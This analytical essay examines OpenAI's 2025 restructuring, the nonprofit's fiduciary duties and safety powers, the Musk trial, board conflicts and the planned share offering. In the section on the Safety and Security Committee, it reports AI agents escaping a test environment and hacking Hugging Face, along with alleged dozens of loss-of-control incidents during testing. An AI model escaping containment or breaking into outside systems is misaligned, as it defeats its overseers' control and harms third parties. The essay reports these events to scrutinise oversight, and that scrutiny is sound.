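On matters other than safety and security, the company's directors balance the mission against stockholders' interests, as the directors of any other PBC do. Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example. If a proposed law would protect the public but cost the company money, the directors may weigh that protection against the cost when deciding how to lobby on it. Prices, access for poorer countries and the use of AI to replace workers probably fall outside paragraph 8 as well.

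This is a large gap because OpenAI's purpose is that AGI should benefit everyone, and safety is only part of that. An AGI could be safe and still enrich very few people. The nonprofit's directors must follow the whole purpose, but on these questions they can act only by appointing and removing the company's directors or by using their vetoes. The coalition's argument from May still applies, because new directors would have the same duty to balance.

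The agreement also doesn't define "safety and security." It refers to "model development and deployment" and to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had not published. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that nearly a year after the agreement, OpenAI still had not publicly explained how it interpreted the phrase. It might cover only tests for dangerous capabilities, or it could also include military contracts and the effects of chatbots on teenagers. The attorneys general have seen more of the documents than the public has, so they may know which interpretation OpenAI uses.

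### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

The recapitalization was much better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan, but it gave the nonprofit much less control than it had before. This table relies mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full management control | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors, has some vetoes, approves safety decisions |
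| Mission above profit | Always | No | On safety and security |
| Control of AGI | Nonprofit | Company, by default | Company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The change in who controls AGI got less attention than the money. Altman told Congress in 2023 that governance of AGI was reserved for the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft had no rights to the technology after that. Now an independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Fortune reported that Microsoft, which received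 about 27% of the company, keeps access to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if they are AGI. The nonprofit can therefore no longer block the sale of AGI on the ground that it would not benefit humanity, unless it can present the problem as one of safety or security.

Whether the financial exchange was fair depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit's $130 billion stake implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. At that value, the old caps would hardly have mattered and a 2% interest would have been worth about $10 billion, so the nonprofit was far better off with the new stake.

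If OpenAI is extremely successful, the nonprofit would get less under the new terms than under the old caps. Obsolete used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to imagine an OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion after AGI. Under the old caps, most of that would have gone to the nonprofit and less than 1% to Microsoft. Under the new terms, the nonprofit's 26% would be worth about $8 trillion, before any dilution from later share issues. The warrant would give it more shares if the company's value rose at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, partly because he thought control alone should have been worth 20% to 40% of the company.

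For a charity with OpenAI's purpose, the extreme case matters more than its low probability suggests. The founders wanted the profits from AGI to go to the public, and the caps would have sent them there in exactly the futures where AGI would otherwise make a few investors enormously rich. The warrant may also make the nonprofit less cautious. Not For Private Gain warned that a tenfold target with a deadline would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, which might influence the Safety and Security Committee.

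Chan Loui and Horwitz had set three conditions for a nonprofit that gave up control. OpenAI's nonprofit kept some control, so the conditions don't strictly apply, but they are still a useful standard.

The first was fair market value, partly in cash or saleable assets. The California agreement relies on a representation that the deal is financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit. Jennings had Moelis's advice, but outsiders cannot check the price without the terms of the warrant. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) also notes that most of the $130 billion was on paper. The attorneys general did not obtain the second, a board with a financially disinterested majority, since only two directors stay off the company's board, far short of a majority.

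The third was monitoring and reporting on AI companies. The committee can monitor OpenAI more closely than an outside watchdog could, but it has no duty to publish what it finds, and the agreement doesn't require the nonprofit to examine other companies. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or protection against the risks of AI. AI resilience is much closer to the charitable purpose than the December plan's grants for health care, education and science.

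### First reactions

Taylor, who chaired the board, called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Delaware senator Chris Coons welcomed the agreement for keeping a nonprofit in charge while letting the company compete. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI was still pending, and his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

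*Not for Private Gain* said the restructuring plainly did not advance the charitable mission but was a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Whitmer thought the outcome was good compared with how OpenAI had actually behaved by 2024, but close to a catastrophe compared with what its founders promised in 2015. The duty of obedience supports the harsher comparison, because the directors had to further the charitable purpose and could not meet that duty by improving on their own earlier plan.

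Other nonprofit leaders objected mainly to the shared directors. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the health-insurance conversions of the 1990s had created foundations with their own boards, while OpenAI's nonprofit and company remained tied together. Separating them in the same way would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, but a charity can control a company and still have an independent board. Observers cited Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. The attorneys general could have asked that most of the nonprofit's directors not sit on the company's board, without weakening the nonprofit's control.

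Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the shared directors were a smaller problem because their duty to the mission gave the attorneys general a continuing way to intervene. Jennings encouraged that view by saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". But Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory, saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The obvious counterexample was the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, which it reversed within days.

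## Has the duty bound the board since October 2025?

No court has decided whether OpenAI's directors have kept to the charitable purpose. The only trial on the subject ended in May 2026 over a filing deadline. The available evidence comes from testimony at that trial, tax filings, advocates' reviews and how OpenAI handled a serious security failure.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had used a charity to build a business. His standing, or right to bring the case, was doubtful from the start. In a March 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Chan Loui listed who can sue over charitable assets under California law: the charity itself, its members, officers and directors, the attorney general, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. The list doesn't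 include ordinary donors, but Musk argued that his emails with the other founders amounted to a contract. The emails didn't provide for the money's return if OpenAI changed course.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 3 March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial. Musk had to show that he was likely to win, and she thought it a toss-up whether his donations had created a trust. But if they had, and the trust was breached, she wrote, the balance of equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so she did not think it unfair to hold them to the existing structure until an early trial. Chan Loui thought the ruling might be a signal to the attorneys general, who had standing to sue.

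The trial took place in spring 2026, months after the recapitalization. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and then took less than two hours to find, on 18 May, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. OpenAI had pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk had replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023.

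The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he planned to appeal. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge expected an appeal to be difficult, because the deadline depended on a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

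The verdict did not settle whether anyone had breached a charitable trust, although OpenAI's lead trial lawyer called it substantive, not technical. The jurors stopped at the first question on their form and never considered the issue. Even if they had gone on, they would have considered whether the founders' exchanges with Musk created a trust, not whether the directors followed the certificate of incorporation. Chan Loui had made this point a year earlier. The nonprofit's assets are charitable because of what OpenAI promised the public, whatever Musk expected when he donated. His delay in suing would probably not count against an attorney general who sued over that promise.

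### The Safety and Security Committee

Directors testified under oath at the trial, and Zico Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the nonprofit has used its powers. Kolter said that the Safety and Security Committee, which he chairs, had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He also said that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), the advocates' coalition, quoted this testimony in a compliance review in September and counted it in OpenAI's favour.

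OpenAI has not published when the two delays happened or why, so it is hard to know how much they hurt the company. One or both may have come before the California agreement, since the committee is older than the agreement. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays the company could easily accept.

In August 2026, OpenAI also paused some of the training and testing of a new model, Astra, until that work met stricter security requirements, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have a critical level of cyber capability. It released the model in early September. The committee has the final say on releases, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that carried a TechCrunch report that month, so it presumably approved this one. But it is not clear that the committee took part in the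 pause. If the managers acted alone, OpenAI deserves credit for caution, but the pause is no evidence that the nonprofit would stop a model that the managers wanted to release.

The July incident is the hardest part of the record for OpenAI. AI agents the company was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain drew attention to the company's earlier decisions. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. These were safety and security decisions, so the California agreement required the company's directors to consider only the mission when overseeing them.

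OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. By September, the company had not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. TechCrunch reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

The committee's mandate covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened in the tests. But the delays Kolter described concerned models awaiting release. Part-time directors can review a finished model, but they can hardly follow daily experiments unless someone reports to them. OpenAI's written rules don't help much. Its Preparedness Framework governs when a model is safe enough to release, but Not For Private Gain found that the company had not updated it since April 2025. The framework therefore doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a release.

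### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November it sued the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, repeatedly put growth ahead of safety, and obstructed the investigation. He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

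OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also described what OpenAI has done since July, including strengthening safeguards and publishing technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta also had incidents, though Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's the most serious. The comparison is a better defence for an ordinary company than for one controlled by a charity, because the nonprofit's directors have to further its purpose, and matching the industry's standard may not be enough.

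If Bonta proves that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, he will also have proved much of what he needs to show a breach of the California agreement. But the complaint's cover cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not charity law. He probably chose those claims for practical reasons. A court hearing them has less reason to defer to directors' judgment, and it can impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, whereas the agreement sets no penalties.

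Other regulators have done the same. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June for deceptive practices. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data and child protection. So most of the legal pressure on OpenAI in 2026 has come from laws that apply to any company. The duty of obedience may have influenced the directors in private, but no regulator is known to have gone to court over it since the recapitalization.

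### The people on both boards

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the California agreement's deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI models from human feedback while working at OpenAI, left in 2021, and later founded a research centre on AI alignment.

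In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In his complaint, Bonta attributes the same words to current and former OpenAI employees. Christiano also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

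*OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades that advocates published a year after the agreement, dismissed Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum and suggested that it was a public relations move. The appointment deserves more credit than that, because Not For Private Gain had asked for a director who knew enough to oversee safety, and Christiano plainly does. But the advocates are right that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the company's board.

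Two of the nine directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July 2026. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, both OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six directors now have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Eight of the nine qualify if only employment counts against a director, because Altman is the only one in management, but only three qualify if commercial ties count too. Four of eight would have passed that stricter test in October 2025, so by that measure the board has become less independent since the deal.

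Altman's interests are the largest. *OpenAI Report Card* put them at more than $2 billion, in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that was in Helion, a fusion company in talks to sell power to OpenAI. About two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation.

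Holding such shares does not by itself breach a duty, since a director can disclose the interest and stay out of the decision. OpenAI has not published enough about its conflicts policy for outsiders to tell whether its directors do this. But the business judgment rule protects only directors without a conflict, so directors with more interests can rely less on a court's deference.

The overlap also weakens the nonprofit's main remedy, its board's power to remove company directors who neglect the mission. Nine of the eleven people voting on a removal would be judging their own conduct or that of fellow company directors. They might still vote for removal. The 2023 board dismissed Altman while he was one of its members, but that board had far fewer ties to the business.

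The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. In September it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff assigned to overseeing the company. At Musk's trial the chair of both boards, Bret Taylor, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description omits the power of the nonprofit's committee to halt the company's releases. The OpenAI Foundation's home page presents the mission and three grant programmes but does not mention supervising the company either.

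In November the company let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such assessments could give the committee better information than it has had. But the assessors don't work for the committee, which would still need its own staff to decide what to ask them and what to do with the answers.

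### A very rich charity

At the end of 2025, the nonprofit's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing reported in December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks this down into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

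The nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would invest at least $1 billion over the following year. It seems to have kept pace. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported in December that the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

A billion dollars is only 0.6% of $167 billion. Not For Private Gain pointed out that a private foundation would have to distribute 5% a year, which here would be more than $8 billion. Few organisations could spend that much well in their first year, so a careful start is defensible. But Altman said in August that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, which makes a careful start harder to defend. If he is right, money the nonprofit spends in the 2030s will come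 too late to influence how AGI first develops.

The grants fit the purpose better than those in the December 2024 plan. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical, accepted that the nonprofit's programmes in disease research, jobs, AI resilience and communities fit the mission. Its greater concern was grants that save the company money. In June the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be supporting the same project from their business funds. If the company would otherwise have paid, the charity has in effect made a gift to the company's shareholders. Private investors and employees hold about three-quarters of the shares by value.

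OpenAI has also reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. It has not said whether the stake it gave would be new shares, which would dilute every owner, or would come out of the nonprofit's holding. If it came out of the nonprofit's holding, the nonprofit alone would bear the cost, and its directors would have to explain how that furthered its charitable purpose.

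Grants of any size cannot make up for poor oversight. OpenAI's nonprofit controls a leading developer of AGI, so it does not fulfill its purpose by curing diseases while the company takes unjustified risks. Its wealth may even make oversight harder because, like the family foundation in *Oberly v. Kirby*, the nonprofit has most of that wealth in a single company. Delaying a model could cost it billions on paper, and its directors will certainly notice that loss, however little weight the law lets them give it.

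### What outsiders can check

Not For Private Gain reviewed twenty of OpenAI's commitments in September. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The coalition identified no proven breach, but OpenAI had published so little that it might not have been able to.

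*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher and less careful. It says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission, but OpenAI changed the mission line on its tax return, not the purpose in the certificate. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had reworded that line six times in nine filings. Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the recapitalization.

The company's first annual report on its progress toward the mission should have settled some of these disputes. The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, so the report was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by September, and there has been no sign of one since. OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year. But this promise is among the simplest in the agreement and the easiest to verify, so missing it would be a bad sign. In September, the Midas Project, a group that monitors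 AI companies, made a related complaint that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. In their opinion piece *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), Bracy and Orson Aguilar say no charity of this kind has ever taken a company it controls public. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. The coalition has asked the Securities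 and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, to make OpenAI disclose what nonprofit control could cost investors.

An offering would not by itself end that control. The nonprofit's Class N shares are separate from its ordinary shares, so it could sell all of its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors. Selling some would make sense because it would pay for grants and make the nonprofit's wealth less dependent on a single company.

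But the nonprofit's ordinary shares also protect the directors it appoints. When the nonprofit held 26%, removing a director against its wishes required the votes of about 90% of the other shares. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have reduced the nonprofit's stake to about 22%, which would lower that figure to about 86%. If the nonprofit sold all its ordinary shares, two-thirds would be enough. The nonprofit would still choose the replacements, but new directors would know that investors could remove them too.

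The offering might make OpenAI more open than the agreement has. Investors will want to know when directors may disregard their interests, and Bracy and Aguilar note that the company's certificate doesn't define "safety and security decisions". To describe the risk properly, OpenAI would have to explain how it reads the phrase. Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the offering.

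If Eldar and Orberg are right about how well companies under nonprofit control perform, public investors need not see the nonprofit as a handicap. But a company can perform well while its parent neglects the charitable purpose, and good returns would make that neglect easier to overlook. The gap in Delaware case law that Latsonas identified will also matter more after an offering, because OpenAI's directors will then face public shareholders with almost no guidance from the courts on how far they may put the mission first, except on safety and security.
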